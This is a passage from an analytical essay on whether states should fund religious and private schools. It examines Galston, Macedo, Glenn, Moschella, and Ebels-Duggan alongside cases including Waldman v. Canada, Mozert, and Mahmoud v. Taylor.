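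Galston replied that the reduction to a regulated voucher system was "not a reductio ad absurdum in my judgment." He meant that vouchers would not be an absurd result, but he did not say that his principle leads to them. He turned to practical and sociological questions, and mentioned research suggesting that pupils leave Catholic schools knowing and caring more about American government than pupils from typical public schools. He added that it was much too early to be sure.

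Macedo answered that Catholic schools are too easy a case. If they promote civic values better than public schools do, even someone who cared only about those values would want to fund them. A presumption in favor of diversity makes a difference only when a school does worse on those values. Macedo suggested that some evangelical schools might encourage intolerance, though he called the evidence tentative and thin. His objection is a good one. When Galston defends vouchers by pointing to good civic results, he gives a reason that Macedo would also accept, and he gave no example of a school that the state should fund despite worse results.

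The two men could still vote for the same law. Macedo thought vouchers were worth trying in Cleveland and Milwaukee, because private schools there might perform public functions better than the existing system. They would disagree if a legislature rejected vouchers. A presumption would require the legislature to give religious families a weighty justification. Macedo thinks the legislature need only have weighed the competing purposes.

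### Permitted, presumed or required?

A liberal pluralist could hold that the state may fund private schools, that it should do so unless it has good reason not to, or that it must.

The Dutch constitution requires the state to pay. *Educating Citizens* (Wolf and Macedo 2004) explains that it gives private schools a right to public funding equal to that of public schools. Galston's commentary in the book places the United States between France, where republicans distrust religious schooling, and the Netherlands. Wolf and Macedo summarize him as warning that school systems reflect their own countries' histories and are hard to transplant, though the commentary was a natural place to recommend the Dutch right if he thought pluralism required funding. The policy from abroad that he thought might be worth importing was the Canadian province of Alberta's model of civic education, in which every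 pupil takes an exam.

The education chapter of *Liberal Pluralism* also counts against requiring the state to pay, because Galston says his theory is consistent with the American system, in which taxes fund public schools but those schools have no monopoly. On his view, then, the Osmans' $4,000 tax does not wrong them. But he does not say that the state may refuse to help with their tuition, so the passage leaves room for a presumption that it should help.

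A better test came near the end of the 2002 event, when Doug Wilson of the Brookings Institution asked whether a state could subsidize associations that encourage civic virtue and merely tolerate illiberal ones. Galston said that it could, "within bounds," but did not specify them. His example was Bob Jones University. The federal government could not order the university to abandon its views on racial separation, but it was justified in withholding a tax exemption. Opposition to racism is a weighty reason, so the example doesn't rule out a presumption in favor of funding. But it shows that Galston requires less justification for withholding money than for giving orders, which is hard to reconcile with step 3 if refusing to fund is supposed to be a burden like any other.

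His other writing on schools adds little about money. In his review of Macedo's *Diversity and Distrust*, he argues that liberals can agree about the aims of education but disagree about the means, and that Catholic schools in many cities are more "common" than the public ones. This is a reason to let a legislature consider vouchers. In the 2011 article, he asks for "maximum feasible scope" for different ways of life in the choices of parents and associations. Someone who already accepted step 3 could take "scope" to include money, but the article's abstract mentions neither vouchers nor public funding.

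Galston's texts therefore support the view that a liberal state may fund private schools. The best evidence that he held a presumption in favor of funding is that he did not reject one when his questioner pressed him, which is too weak to attribute the view to him. Most of what he says goes against the view that the state must fund these schools.

Value pluralism would still count against a legislature that funded Catholic schools but not Muslim ones because it considered Islam an inferior way of life. But the legislature could correct this by funding neither, so his theory does not guarantee anyone funding. Parents who want a firmer claim need another basis, usually freedom of conscience. Education Next's *Fanatical Secularism* combines this freedom with the idea that a right people cannot exercise "isn't really a right."

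## Does freedom of conscience give parents a claim on public money?

Charles Glenn, the education scholar who wrote the Education Next essay, thinks freedom of conscience does give parents a claim on public money. He argues that parents have a fundamental right to choose the schooling that will shape their children's understanding of the world, and that families who can't afford private tuition or a move to the suburbs should be able to exercise it too. In *Educational freedom in the context of religion* (2012), he concludes that American parents who want a religious education but can't pay for it on top of their school taxes have no educational freedom.

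In *Carson v. Makin, Free Exercise, and the Selective Funding of State-Run Schools*, the philosopher Moschella (2025) shares Hamburger's concern about states that make schooling compulsory and offer it free only in their own schools. She calls this coercion when families cannot afford an alternative. Richer families can refuse, but they lose the public funding. She cites a religious father of five who calculated that his family had given up $845,000 of it.

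The combined argument is that the state makes children attend school, and school shapes what they believe. Parents have a right of conscience over how that happens, but poor parents can't exercise it unless somebody else pays, so the state should pay.

The conscience argument is weakest where it moves from having a right to being owed the means to use it. A poor man has a right to publish a newspaper, but the state doesn't owe him a printing press. A Muslim who cannot afford to travel to Mecca still has freedom of religion. But the state must pay for some rights. American states must provide lawyers for poor people accused of serious crimes, and one good reason is that the state itself put them on trial. Glenn's principle is much more plausible when the state has created the need. The conscience argument therefore seems to depend on schooling being compulsory more than Glenn's own version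 suggests.

### What the treaties promise parents

Glenn says that international human rights covenants protect the parents' right. The covenants protect parents' choice of schooling but don't require states to pay for it.

Under article 18(4) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states agree to respect parents' liberty to have their children educated in religion and morals according to the parents' own convictions. Defending Ontario's school funding before the UN Human Rights Committee in *Arieh Hollis Waldman v. Canada* (1999), Canada argued that the drafters had expressly considered whether the article gave parents a right to state-funded religious schools and had decided that it did not. The Committee, made up of independent experts who hear complaints under the Covenant, has mainly used the article to limit what public schools do. If they teach a particular religion,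 they must offer exemptions or alternatives that accommodate other parents.

Article 13 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights looks more promising for Glenn, but the UN committee that oversees this second covenant said in a 1999 commentary that states need not fund non-public schools. The article makes primary education compulsory and free for everyone, and it commits states to respect parents' choice of non-public schools that meet minimum standards. A parent might combine these provisions and ask the state to make her chosen school free. The committee rejected that duty, although it said that a state that funds some non-public schools may not discriminate. The United States has signed this covenant but never ratified it.

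Article 2 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights requires a state to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in everything it does in education. In 1968 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on complaints from French-speaking parents in Belgium who wanted schooling in French. The court held that the protocol does not oblige a state to set up or subsidize any particular type of education, but that an otherwise lawful policy can violate the Convention if it discriminates.

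### Catholic schools and a Hebrew day school

Arieh Waldman, a Jewish father in Ontario, paid $14,050 in 1994 to send his two children to Bialik Hebrew Day School in Toronto. A federal tax credit reduced the cost to about $10,800, or roughly 15 percent of his household's net income. He also paid local property taxes that supported public schools. A Catholic neighbor could have sent two children to a Catholic school without paying tuition.

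Ontario's policy came from the bargain that created Canada in 1867. The new province was 82 percent Protestant and 17 percent Catholic, and the constitution guaranteed Catholic schools so that the majority could not take them away. By 1991 Protestants made up 44 percent of the population and Catholics 36 percent. In *Adler v. Ontario* (1996), Calvinist, Sikh, Hindu, Muslim and Jewish parents asked the Supreme Court of Canada for equivalent funding. They lost because the constitution required the funding of Catholic schools, and the court would not use its equality guarantee against another part of the same document.

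Waldman took his complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee, where Canada defended the policy by citing the constitutional guarantee. The Committee replied that putting a distinction in a constitution does not make it reasonable, and it had seen nothing to show that Catholics were still at a disadvantage compared with Jews who wanted religious schools. Canada also said that Ontario's Catholic schools were public and that the province funded no private schools. The Committee answered that other faiths' schools were private "by necessity," because they had no way to join the public system. Finally, Canada argued that secular public schools teach children of different backgrounds to live together. The Committee did not dispute this aim but said it could not justify funding only Catholic schools.

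In November 1999 the Committee found that Canada had violated Waldman's right to equal protection against discrimination under article 26 of the Covenant. It also stated that the Covenant does not oblige states to fund religious schools, but that a state that funds some needs reasonable and objective grounds for leaving out others. The Committee saw no need to rule separately on freedom of religion. Waldman's claim was narrower than Glenn's, because his lawyers had made clear that they were alleging a violation only of the equal enjoyment of that freedom, not of the freedom by itself.

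One member, Martin Scheinin, went a little further in a separate opinion. He thought the Covenant's protection of minorities gives states a positive duty to promote instruction in minority religions, which they could meet with optional classes in public schools. Where parents want a whole school, he would let a state consider whether there are enough children to make it viable, as there were in Ontario's Jewish community.

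Ontario did not comply with the decision. According to the UN records in *Canada Follow-up*, the province replied in February 2000 that it had no plans to extend funding to private religious schools or their pupils' parents, and that it would keep funding Catholic schools. Waldman reported in January 2004 that nobody had yet implemented the decision. The province introduced a tax credit for private school tuition in 2001, but a new government soon repealed it.

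Another group of Jewish parents and grandparents later sued Ontario. Fasken's *Faith in Funding* (2023) explains that they wanted the province to give other religious schools the same support as Catholic schools, not to stop funding Catholic schools. In *Ontario (Education) v. Grassroots for Affordable Jewish Education Inc* (2026), the Court of Appeal for Ontario refused to let the case proceed because *Adler* had already settled it. The court endorsed a lower court's reasoning that international law cannot invalidate a provision of Canada's constitution. In April 2026 the families applied to the Supreme Court of Canada, which by mid-May had not announced whether it would hear them.

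### Equal treatment can mean no money

The Committee told Canada to end the discrimination but did not say how. Ontario could have funded Jewish schools or stopped funding Catholic ones, and Waldman's lawyers accepted that ending the Catholic funding would be a policy decision for the government. Newfoundland made roughly that choice. Eight denominations, together representing 90 percent of its population, each had the right to run publicly funded schools until the province replaced them with a single public system that allows religious observance when parents request it.

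A right to equal treatment therefore protects parents from being denied money that others receive, and a state can satisfy it by giving the money to no one. In *Funding Religious Schools*, the philosopher Brighouse (2004) argues similarly that a religious school's success in meeting the state's secular goals shows, at best, that its religious character is no reason to withhold funds. It does not follow that the state should fund all such schools, or any. Brighouse suspects that funding some religious schools, with suitable regulation, would be good policy in the United States, but he bases this on the likely effects on the whole school system.

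Moschella tries to derive a right to funding from equal treatment. She starts from the U.S. Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Carson v. Makin*. Some remote districts in Maine have no public secondary school, so the state pays tuition at private schools that parents choose, but since 1981 it had excluded religious schools. The Court held that this violated the free exercise of religion, because a state may not exclude people from an otherwise available public benefit because of their religious exercise. In his dissent, Justice Breyer asked whether a district that pays for public schools must now pay equivalent sums to parents who want religious ones. He meant this as a warning, but Moschella thinks the answer is yes.

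Moschella reasons that free education is a public benefit, and that some parents cannot accept it in a secular school without violating a religious duty. She compares them to the Seventh-day Adventist in *Sherbert v. Verner*, who lost her job for refusing to work on her sabbath and was then denied unemployment benefits. The Supreme Court ruled in the worker's favor. One objection is that states that fund only public schools also exclude secular private schools, so they do not single out religion. Moschella grants this about the schools but replies that some parents lose the benefit solely because of their beliefs.

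Her reply seems mistaken about the word "solely." A state that funds only its own schools gives nothing to any parent who turns them down, whether for religious reasons or because they prefer Montessori. *Sherbert* supports her better, since it shows that a rule can unlawfully burden religion without mentioning it. But the Adventist in that case wanted the same cash benefit as other unemployed people, whereas these parents want the state to buy a different service. If conscience entitled people to that, believers who could not use public hospitals could ask the state to pay for religious ones. Canada raised this worry in *Waldman*, where it denied that being active in marriages, churches and hospitals obliged the state to pay for their religious side.

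Moschella's conclusion is not American law. She acknowledges that Chief Justice Roberts avoided it in his *Carson* opinion by stressing the differences between Maine's tuition program and a public school system.

### Paying for beliefs one rejects

Taxpayers have consciences too. If the state funds religious schools, an atheist must help pay for lessons that Jesus rose from the dead, and a Baptist must help pay for Catholic teaching about the Pope. Breyer's dissent quotes Thomas Jefferson, who called it "sinful and tyrannical" to make a man pay to spread opinions he disbelieves.

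*These preschools say their faith bars them from serving LGBTQ families* (Schimke, 2026) also describes a Colorado preschool case that adds another group of objectors, gay taxpayers. If the Catholic preschools win, these taxpayers will help pay for preschools that could turn their own children away.

Moschella and other defenders of religious schools reply that common schools already do this to dissenters. She argues that all citizens must pay for curricula that many consider false and harmful, especially about marriage, sexuality and gender. The Christian Science Monitor's *Don't make public schools a state church* compares the public school system to the established churches of early America, whose dissenters also paid twice. In its account, German Lutherans joined the Catholic objectors in the nineteenth century, some evangelicals left public schools in the 1960s after the Supreme Court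 ended official prayer and devotional Bible reading there, and homeschooling families followed.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks that only religious schools raise a problem of conscience, though it leaves open whether a common school could avoid the problem by staying neutral. But vouchers have the same problem, because atheists and Baptists still pay for each other's schools. Dissenting parents gain a school they can use, which makes the burden fairer, but taxpayers still fund teaching they reject. Moschella's prediction that universal school choice would remove this kind of strife at its source therefore looks too optimistic. Jefferson's principle was also too strict to allow vouchers, since his Virginia statute for religious freedom condemned even forcing a man to support a teacher of his own faith.

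If taxpayers could veto any spending that violated their conscience, governments could do very little. Pacifists, for example, could block spending on armies. Human rights law gives such objections little weight. In *Grant Tadman et al v. Canada* (1999), a group of Ontarians asked the Human Rights Committee to find that the province's funding of Catholic schools was discriminatory. Unlike Waldman, they wanted the funding to stop. The Committee would not consider the complaint because they had not shown that the funding harmed them.

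Glenn's more constructive answer is positive neutrality. On this view, government may support religious organizations when the benefits are mainly social and the organizations provide them especially well, or in a way that respects the consciences of the people they serve. Taxpayers then pay for children to become literate, competent adults, and the religion is the parents' business. This is harder to accept because many parents want schools to combine the two. Kroeker (2003), in *Making a Case for State Supported Religious Schooling*, recalls Mennonite parents in Alberta who wanted a school in which the whole curriculum referred to their faith. Public money for arithmetic lessons in such a school also pays for the religious teaching in them.

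### Should the state leave schooling alone?

Common schools and vouchers both make people pay for teaching they reject. If that is wrong, perhaps the state should not pay for schooling at all. The philosopher Otteson defends this conclusion in *Freedom of Religion and Public Schooling*. He expects his readers to agree that conscience bars the state from subsidizing churches, requiring attendance at them or prescribing their doctrines. He argues that religious practice has this protection because it comes from deep beliefs about how to live, and that decisions about educating one's children come from the same kind of belief. Consistency then requires ruling out school subsidies, compulsory attendance and curriculum standards too.

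Otteson says that someone who uncritically accepts her parents' religion still has freedom of conscience, just as a landowner need not farm his land to own it. This puts him close to Galston, who also protects unexamined convictions, but Galston accepts compulsory schooling and civic education.

Educational pluralists agree with Otteson that schooling is a matter of conscience, but they want the state to keep paying for it and regulating it. Glenn insists that choice needs common standards, and he would close schools that demonstrably harm children. The Christian Science Monitor essay also leaves government responsible for ensuring that the public is educated. Kroeker, who supports funding religious schools, warns that arguing only from parents' rights can mean overlooking the quality of the education.

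Pluralists have good reasons to stop short of Otteson's conclusion. Otteson compares a parent's decision about schooling to an adult's decision about church, but the parent is deciding for a child, who may grow up unable to read if the parent neglects schooling. Otteson's conclusion would also badly hurt Glenn's poor families. Without school taxes they would have no free school of any kind, and the right to choose would be limited even more to people with money.

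Otteson's principle may allow for such a claim. He says societies should build the political structures needed to protect conscience, and he notes that some people defend public health care on that basis, since people need health to form beliefs and act on them. A pluralist could defend school vouchers the same way. Pluralists can also reject his starting point. Germany collects taxes for its recognized churches, and some people who value conscience consider this acceptable so long as the state treats religions fairly.

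But pluralists who stop short of Otteson's position accept that the state may tax dissenters and impose standards on their children's schools for a public purpose, so they can no longer treat conscience as inviolable. Defenders of the common school can then argue that educating children together is also an important public purpose. To answer them, pluralists need evidence that varied schools serve the public about as well as common schools do, and an appeal to freedom of conscience is not such evidence.

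### What compulsory attendance adds

The parents in *Adler* argued mainly that Ontario compelled children to attend school while conscience kept their families out of the free public and Catholic schools, leaving them to pay the high cost of religious education. The Canadian courts decided the case on the history of Catholic schools, so their rulings give little indication of how strong this argument is elsewhere.

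Like the Osmans, Waldman would presumably have paid for a religious education with or without an attendance law, so his complaint about discrimination did not depend on compulsion. Glenn's complaint about poor families would also still apply if such a law were repealed, because a mother who couldn't afford the religious school she wanted would still be unable to send her child there. Without compulsion, though, her situation would be much more like that of the man without a printing press, since the state would merely be offering her a free school that she didn't want.

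Compulsory schooling makes the most difference to a parent who objects to every free school within reach and can't pay for another, because the law forces her to send her child to a school she believes will seriously harm the child. She has a strong claim to some way out, but it need not involve public money. When Alberta prosecuted the Mennonite parents under its attendance law in 1978, a judge acquitted them, accepting that educating their children was an expression of their faith. They got permission to run their own school but no grant. Exemptions from particular lessons will satisfy some parents, and others can teach at home.

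A single mother who works full time may be unable to use any of these exits. If she objects to the whole school, excusing her child from a few lessons won't help, and neither will permission to teach at home, because she has to earn a living. Public money may be her only practical way to escape the compulsion. In her case the conscience argument does support a claim to funding, but it does so for far fewer families than Glenn and Moschella want to help.

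## Can a single school be neutral among ways of life?

Many defenders of the common school hope it can be roughly neutral about how to live. Teachers would explain many religions and moral outlooks, recommend none, and leave the rest to families. If teachers can do that, a parent who objects to a whole school would have much less to object to. The state could then answer most complaints of conscience by improving lessons, and would have less reason to pay for other kinds of school.

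The philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan thinks a single school cannot be neutral among ways of life. In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, she addresses political liberals, who think a state should use its power over people only in ways it can justify to them. Most political liberals favor common schools, but she argues that their own principles count against common schools.

### Arguments that fellow citizens can accept

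Political liberals hold that the state owes a justification to reasonable citizens, but need not satisfy everyone. For Ebels-Duggan, "reasonable" describes a moral attitude, not intelligence or good evidence. A reasonable citizen values what Rawls called civic friendship, which means using the power of the state together with her fellow citizens instead of against them. She also recognizes that some of them have convictions that conflict with hers. She will therefore sometimes give up a policy she believes in because others could not accept the case for it.

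Rawls and most of his followers infer that citizens should set their religious and philosophical views aside when they argue about basic laws. Ebels-Duggan proposes a different test. A policy passes if every reasonable citizen can accept the justification for it without denying her own worldview. This test allows some religious arguments, because nobody has to deny her worldview when all the citizens share the value being appealed to. It also rules out some nonreligious arguments. Suppose a school makes every pupil eat the same lunch, including pork, because the food is nourishing and nobody has a good reason to refuse it. Jews and Muslims who believe their religion forbids pork could not accept that justification without denying their own worldview.

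Ebels-Duggan admits that some questions have no answer that passes the test, and that other values can outweigh civic friendship. Failing the test therefore counts heavily against a policy but does not always rule it out.

### Four kinds of school

Schooling raises the problem sharply because many parents see passing on their values as a duty. A father can lose a vote about a preference and still think the result fair. But if he believes that a policy makes him fail in a duty to his daughter, he cannot also believe that the policy is justified. Ebels-Duggan describes four ways a school might treat parents' worldviews. She numbers them, but short names make the argument easier to follow:

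- A *sheltered* school teaches only the parents' worldview and hides the others.
- A *committed* school teaches about many worldviews and presents the parents' own as true or best.
- A *neutral* school presents many worldviews, including the parents', and favors none.
- An *official* school teaches one worldview that the state has chosen.

Of these, only the neutral school seems like one all families could share, but Ebels-Duggan argues that in practice it becomes an official school.

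Her main example is a lesson about careers. Most parents are happy for a teacher to describe many jobs and tell the children that the choice is theirs. But suppose some of the children come from pacifist families, and the teacher has to decide what to say about the army. If she says that soldiering is wrong, she sides with the pacifists. If she says that it is a job like nursing or plumbing, good for people who like that sort of thing, she sounds neutral but is telling the pacifists' children that their parents are mistaken, because pacifists think nobody may choose a military career. She could leave the army off the list, but children can learn something from the omission too, and a soldier's child may notice it.

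People disagree about which choices are matters of taste, and that is a moral disagreement. They also disagree about which questions are still open. Nearly all parents want a school to treat it as settled that racism is wrong. Some parents think it is just as settled that Christianity is true, some think it is just as settled that Christianity is false, and others want their children to keep an open mind. A school that tries to please all of them will still treat Christianity as true, as false, or as an open question.

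A careful teacher might try reporting the disagreement. She could say that some people think soldiers do honorable work, that others think fighting is always wrong, and that the children can talk about it at home. This does not imply that both views are equally good. Ebels-Duggan accepts that presenting views evenhandedly differs from teaching that they are equally good, but she doubts that young children can tell the difference. If a teacher speaks kindly of every view, they will probably conclude that she thinks all of them are fine. Teaching children to see the best in other people's beliefs, which every reasonable parent should want, makes that conclusion more likely. (An AI model that a child asks about joining the army would face a similar difficulty.)

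This part of Ebels-Duggan's argument is a claim about child psychology, which she supports with reasoning instead of experiments. The claim is plausible for six-year-olds but much less so for sixteen-year-olds, who can understand that a teacher is keeping her opinion to herself. Ebels-Duggan says the worry is strongest for early education.

Wolterstorff, whom she quotes in a note, gives a version of the argument that does not depend on the children's age. As a matter of conscience, some parents believe their children's education should have no religious setting, and others believe it must have one. No single school can satisfy both groups, however skillful its teachers are.

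### What did the Mozert parents want?

Ebels-Duggan applies her argument to *Mozert*, the Tennessee case in which Galston thought the schools should have accommodated objecting parents. In 1983 the Hawkins County school board adopted Holt, Rinehart and Winston reading textbooks for the first eight grades. The board wanted the stories to teach reading and acquaint children with different ways of life. The casebook editors Gillman, Graber and Whittington write in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* that conservative Christian parents objected to material about evolution, magic, women with successful careers and a "one world society."

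The parents offered to teach reading at home and have their children take the same state tests as everyone else. They did not ask the schools to drop the books. Some schools agreed at first, but within weeks the board made the readers compulsory, and schools suspended children who refused them. Seven families sued, and lawyers for the state and the board warned that alternative readers "would create chaos in the classroom," Education Week reported. The trial judge sided with the families, letting the children spend reading lessons in the library or study hall and awarding $51,531 in damages.

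In August 1987 three appeal judges unanimously reversed him, for different reasons. Chief Judge Pierce Lively held that reading and discussing a story does not commit a child to believing it. He said the case would have been different if the schools had made pupils say that all religions are "merely different roads to God." Schools may teach civil tolerance, the idea that people of every faith have the same rights, but not that every faith is equally true. Judge Cornelia Kennedy added that even if the readers burdened the parents' religion, the state's interest in teaching children to think about difficult moral questions would justify it.

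Judge Danny Boggs reluctantly agreed with the result. He thought that requiring these children to study the books made them do something their religion forbade, noting that until the 1960s the Catholic Church had treated reading certain books as a mortal sin. But he found no Supreme Court precedent that let such objections limit a curriculum. He acknowledged that, as a consequence, a school could assign readings that were overwhelmingly negative about Jews, and Jewish pupils could not claim a burden on their religion as long as the school did not teach a religious doctrine as true. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

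Political theorists have mostly taken the parents to be objecting to their children's mere exposure to other beliefs. Amy Gutmann, whom Ebels-Duggan quotes, thinks the parents rejected the difference between learning about a belief and being taught to hold it. Macedo's chapter *Multiculturalism and the Religious Right* also concentrates on exposure, though he concedes more to the parents than Lively did, accepting that evenhanded reading textbooks make it harder for them to pass on their faith. He compares the parents to Bishop Hughes, who in 1840 objected to school readings that described New York's religious communities living peacefully together, because he feared the readings would make religion look like a matter of choice.

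Macedo still thinks the parents' request threatens the core of civic education. A liberal democracy depends on citizens who respect each other's rights, and he doubts that schools can teach children tolerance without showing them the religious diversity around them.

Ebels-Duggan agrees that it would be unreasonable for parents to demand a sheltered school, because a child who knows nothing of other people's views cannot learn to cooperate with those people. But she denies that the *Mozert* parents were demanding one. The parents said they could accept lessons about other religions if teachers presented those religions as mistaken. She compares this request to the way a good school teaches about racism, describing racist beliefs and their history while saying clearly that they are wrong. On her reading, the parents wanted a committed school and objected to books that treated all the views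 as equally good.

The trial evidence partly supports Ebels-Duggan. Macedo, who does not support the parents' case, also reports that they wanted their children to learn that other religious views are false. But one parent testified that merely exposing her child to some of the ideas violated her convictions. Ebels-Duggan acknowledges this and says she is defending the strongest version of the complaint, so her account is better as an argument than as a description of what all seven families thought.

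Her reading also makes the parents harder to satisfy. They complained that only three of the 47 stories connected with religion were Christian and that none was Protestant. But better balance would not have been enough, because according to Lively they admitted that any reading course dealing with values would offend them unless it affirmed their beliefs. No public school could affirm their beliefs in a class of children from different faiths without wronging other families.

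### The Maryland storybooks

In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Lively's emphasis on exposure in a similar case, *Mahmoud et al. v. Taylor et al* (2025). The case concerned five storybooks with gay or transgender characters, which Montgomery County, Maryland, had added to English lessons from kindergarten to fifth grade. In one, a prince falls in love with the knight who helps him defeat a dragon, and the whole kingdom cheers at their wedding.

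At first the schools told parents when teachers would use the books and excused children whose parents objected. In March 2023 the school board ended both practices. Officials said the growing number of requests was disrupting classes, and that seeing classmates leave could stigmatize pupils who recognized themselves or their families in the stories. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued, and two of the families moved their sons to private schools.

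The Court held, by six votes to three, that the parents should have advance notice and the right to withdraw their children while the lawsuit continued. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a school burdens parents' religious exercise when its teaching poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. Judges should consider the children's age, the parents' beliefs, and whether teachers present the material neutrally or pressure pupils to conform, even if the school calls the lesson "exposure". A school that imposes such a burden has to show that it is pursuing an interest of the highest importance by the least burdensome means. The board could not show this, partly because it already excused children from sex education.

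Alito relied heavily on the board's guidance for teachers. One document suggested that if parents worried the school was teaching children to reject their family's values, teachers could say the aim was to show that "there is no one 'right' or 'normal' way to be." This reply illustrates Ebels-Duggan's argument better than anything in the Tennessee case. The board meant it to reassure parents that the schools were not taking sides, but Muslim and Catholic parents who believe that there *is* a right way to live would take it as a denial of their faith.

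Alito did not go as far as Ebels-Duggan, since testing whether teachers present material neutrally assumes that they can. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, thought Montgomery County had come close enough to neutrality. She pointed to another suggested reply, for a child who says that being gay is wrong in her religion: "I understand that is what you believe, but not everyone believes that." The teacher would then still ask for kindness.

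The justices even disagreed about the meaning of one line of the guidance, which told teachers to answer "That comment is hurtful" when a pupil said that a character can't be a boy if he was born a girl. Alito saw the answer as a rebuke to a religious belief. Sotomayor thought it was a rebuke for an insult, because the imagined pupil had begun by saying "That's weird." If judges who have studied the sentence closely cannot agree on whether it is neutral, a teacher improvising in front of seven-year-olds has little chance of satisfying everyone.

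Walsh (2025), in *Supreme Court Sides With Parents in LGBTQ+ Curriculum Opt-Out Case*, called the decision significant for schools nationwide. The order protected only the parents who had sued, but the principle binds every American public school. So in 2026, a school that assigns books like these to young children has to be ready to excuse pupils whose parents object on religious grounds.

It is unclear how much further the duty extends. The order covers "any other similar book," a phrase Alito did not define. Sotomayor warned that objections to evolution, interfaith marriage or women's achievements could follow. In *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, Uddin (2025) reads the decision more narrowly, as a careful ruling about moral instruction for young children that does not give anyone a broad license to erase gay people from public schools.

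The principle is also limited because it rests on the free exercise of religion. A Quaker parent who objected to lessons celebrating the army could try to use it, but a pacifist atheist with the same objection probably could not. Galston wants to protect secular convictions as well as religious ones, so he would have reason to find this arbitrary.

### Can exemptions replace separate schools?

Opt-outs can preserve the common school without requiring every child to sit through every lesson. They also help parents who can't afford to leave. Defenders of the board's policy had suggested that unhappy parents could choose private school or homeschooling. Alito called it insulting to tell parents this when the alternatives can be prohibitively expensive. Many private elementary schools in the county charge $10,000 a year or more.

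There is little evidence about how well opt-outs work. Sotomayor predicted "chaos," the same word the lawyers in Tennessee had used almost forty years earlier. Boggs noted at the time that nobody had testified to any actual problem with the alternative lessons that some Tennessee schools had briefly allowed. Alito cited Pennsylvania, Minnesota and Arizona, which he said let parents opt out broadly without widespread consequences. Sotomayor replied that only a handful of states allow parents to opt out of anything they find objectionable, and that some of these expect parents to pay for a substitute lesson. Montgomery County tried opt-outs and gave them up within a year, though its critics say it could have confined the books to a separate unit.

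These cases suggest that opt-outs become difficult to manage when many families object, or when a school spreads the contested material through the whole curriculum instead of teaching it at predictable times.

An opt-out also works only if there is a particular lesson to leave. Eamonn Callan, another philosopher whom Ebels-Duggan cites, uses the term "hidden curriculum" for the attitudes pupils pick up simply by taking part in a school, and a child cannot be excused from those while attending. An exemption also does not give parents the religious setting that Wolterstorff describes. Schools may even drop contested books to avoid tracking who is excused, as Sotomayor fears. Pupils whose parents wanted the books would then lose them too, and the school would have taken a side by removing them.

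For reasons like these, Education Next's *Parents Win Key Supreme Court Test in Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) suggests that the decision could strengthen the case for universal school choice. Alito wrote that a state may not make free education conditional on parents' accepting lessons that burden their religion. Exemptions from particular lessons do not remove that condition for a family that objects to the entire school. But the Court ordered only that parents be notified and allowed to opt out, and Alito stressed that the parents were not asking to control the curriculum. To require the state to pay tuition, a court would need something like Moschella's argument that the state must offer free education in a form religious parents can use.

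Ebels-Duggan argues that parents should have considerable latitude, within limits, to choose the worldview in which their children learn. She lists home schooling, vouchers, charter schools and exemptions like the one the *Mozert* parents requested, but says there are too many practical questions for her to choose among them.

### Almost neutral, too few, and unreasonable

Even if no school can be perfectly neutral, some come much closer than others. A teacher who says that people disagree about war wrongs a pacifist family much less than one who invites a recruiter to lead the lesson. Boggs's hypothetical about readings hostile to Jews also illustrates this. If every school that falls short of neutrality were simply an official school, the Holt readers would be no better than those hostile readings, which is absurd. Partial neutrality is therefore worth having, and Ebels-Duggan's argument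 does not show otherwise.

She could grant this and still say that parental choice is better, because all reasonable citizens could accept it. But taxpayers who think it sinful to fund another faith's schools say, like the *Mozert* parents, that the policy makes them violate a duty. If the parents' complaint counts against a common school, the taxpayers' complaint should count against vouchers. Exemptions and home schooling mostly avoid this problem because they require much less of other taxpayers.

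Ebels-Duggan admits another gap in cases like Weinstock's, where parents want schools to show their daughters only a narrow range of careers. She suspects that no education would be acceptable both to these parents and to citizens who care about the girls' independence. She also defends committed schools against the objections that they would limit children's independence or teach them to disrespect outsiders.

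Choice also does less for small minorities. Suppose a town has 400 schoolchildren, and a school needs about 100 to survive. The town's 250 secular children can fill one school and its 120 Catholic children another, but its 20 Muslim and 10 Mennonite children are too few for schools of their own, so their parents must choose between two schools that teach somebody else's worldview. Sotomayor counts more than 370 religious groups in the United States, and few of them could fill a school in most places. A secular school that tries hard to be fair and readily grants exemptions may help the Muslim and Mennonite families more than a voucher would. These families could end up worse off if the Catholic families left the secular school, because fewer families would then press it to accommodate religion.

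Ebels-Duggan defines reasonable parents broadly, requiring only that they value cooperating with people who disagree with them. Her argument depends heavily on this definition, because it guarantees that reasonable parents value civic friendship, and so she can expect them to pass it on to their children. But a state that funds schools has to deal with actual parents, and it cannot directly observe their attitudes.

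The disagreement over *Mozert* shows how hard it is to judge whether parents are reasonable. From the same trial, Gutmann reads the parents as unreasonable, while on Ebels-Duggan's reading they can count as reasonable. Officials are unlikely to judge better, especially when the parents are criticizing them. According to Alito, one Montgomery County board member suggested that the objecting parents were comparable to white supremacists. Sotomayor thinks the member was only worrying about who else might ask for exemptions. The parents had told the court that everyone deserves respect, whatever their sexual orientation or gender identity.

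## What do educational pluralists propose, and what must funded schools do in return?

Ebels-Duggan wants parents to have more say over the worldview in which their children learn, but she leaves the choice of policy to others. Ashley Berner, who directs the Johns Hopkins Institute for Education Policy, has worked out a policy in books published in 2017 and 2024 and in a paper for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. She wants American states to fund many kinds of school and hold all of them to the same academic standards. Much of her historical account comes from Charles Glenn, who was the Massachusetts official responsible for racial equity in schools from 1970 to 1991.

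### Different schools, shared content

Berner (2019), in *The Case for Educational Pluralism in the U.S*, makes five claims:

- Every family should be able to reach a school that suits it. Parents with money already can, by moving house or paying tuition.
- No school is neutral, because every school teaches children something about meaning and the good life, whether or not it intends to.
- Education is a common good as well as a private one. Other people's children will grow up to vote and work, so everybody has an interest in what they learn.
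- Education belongs to civil society, the churches, charities and associations that stand between the individual and the state.
- Pluralism makes good academic and civic results more likely, because it encourages schools to have a strong culture and a demanding curriculum.

The claim about neutrality resembles Ebels-Duggan's. In a later paper for Cardus, a Canadian Christian think tank, Berner credits an older version to John Coons and Stephen Sugarman, two Berkeley law professors writing in 1978. They thought public schools also teach through what they leave out, so pupils who never hear about religion in class learn that it is unimportant or doesn't belong in public discussion.

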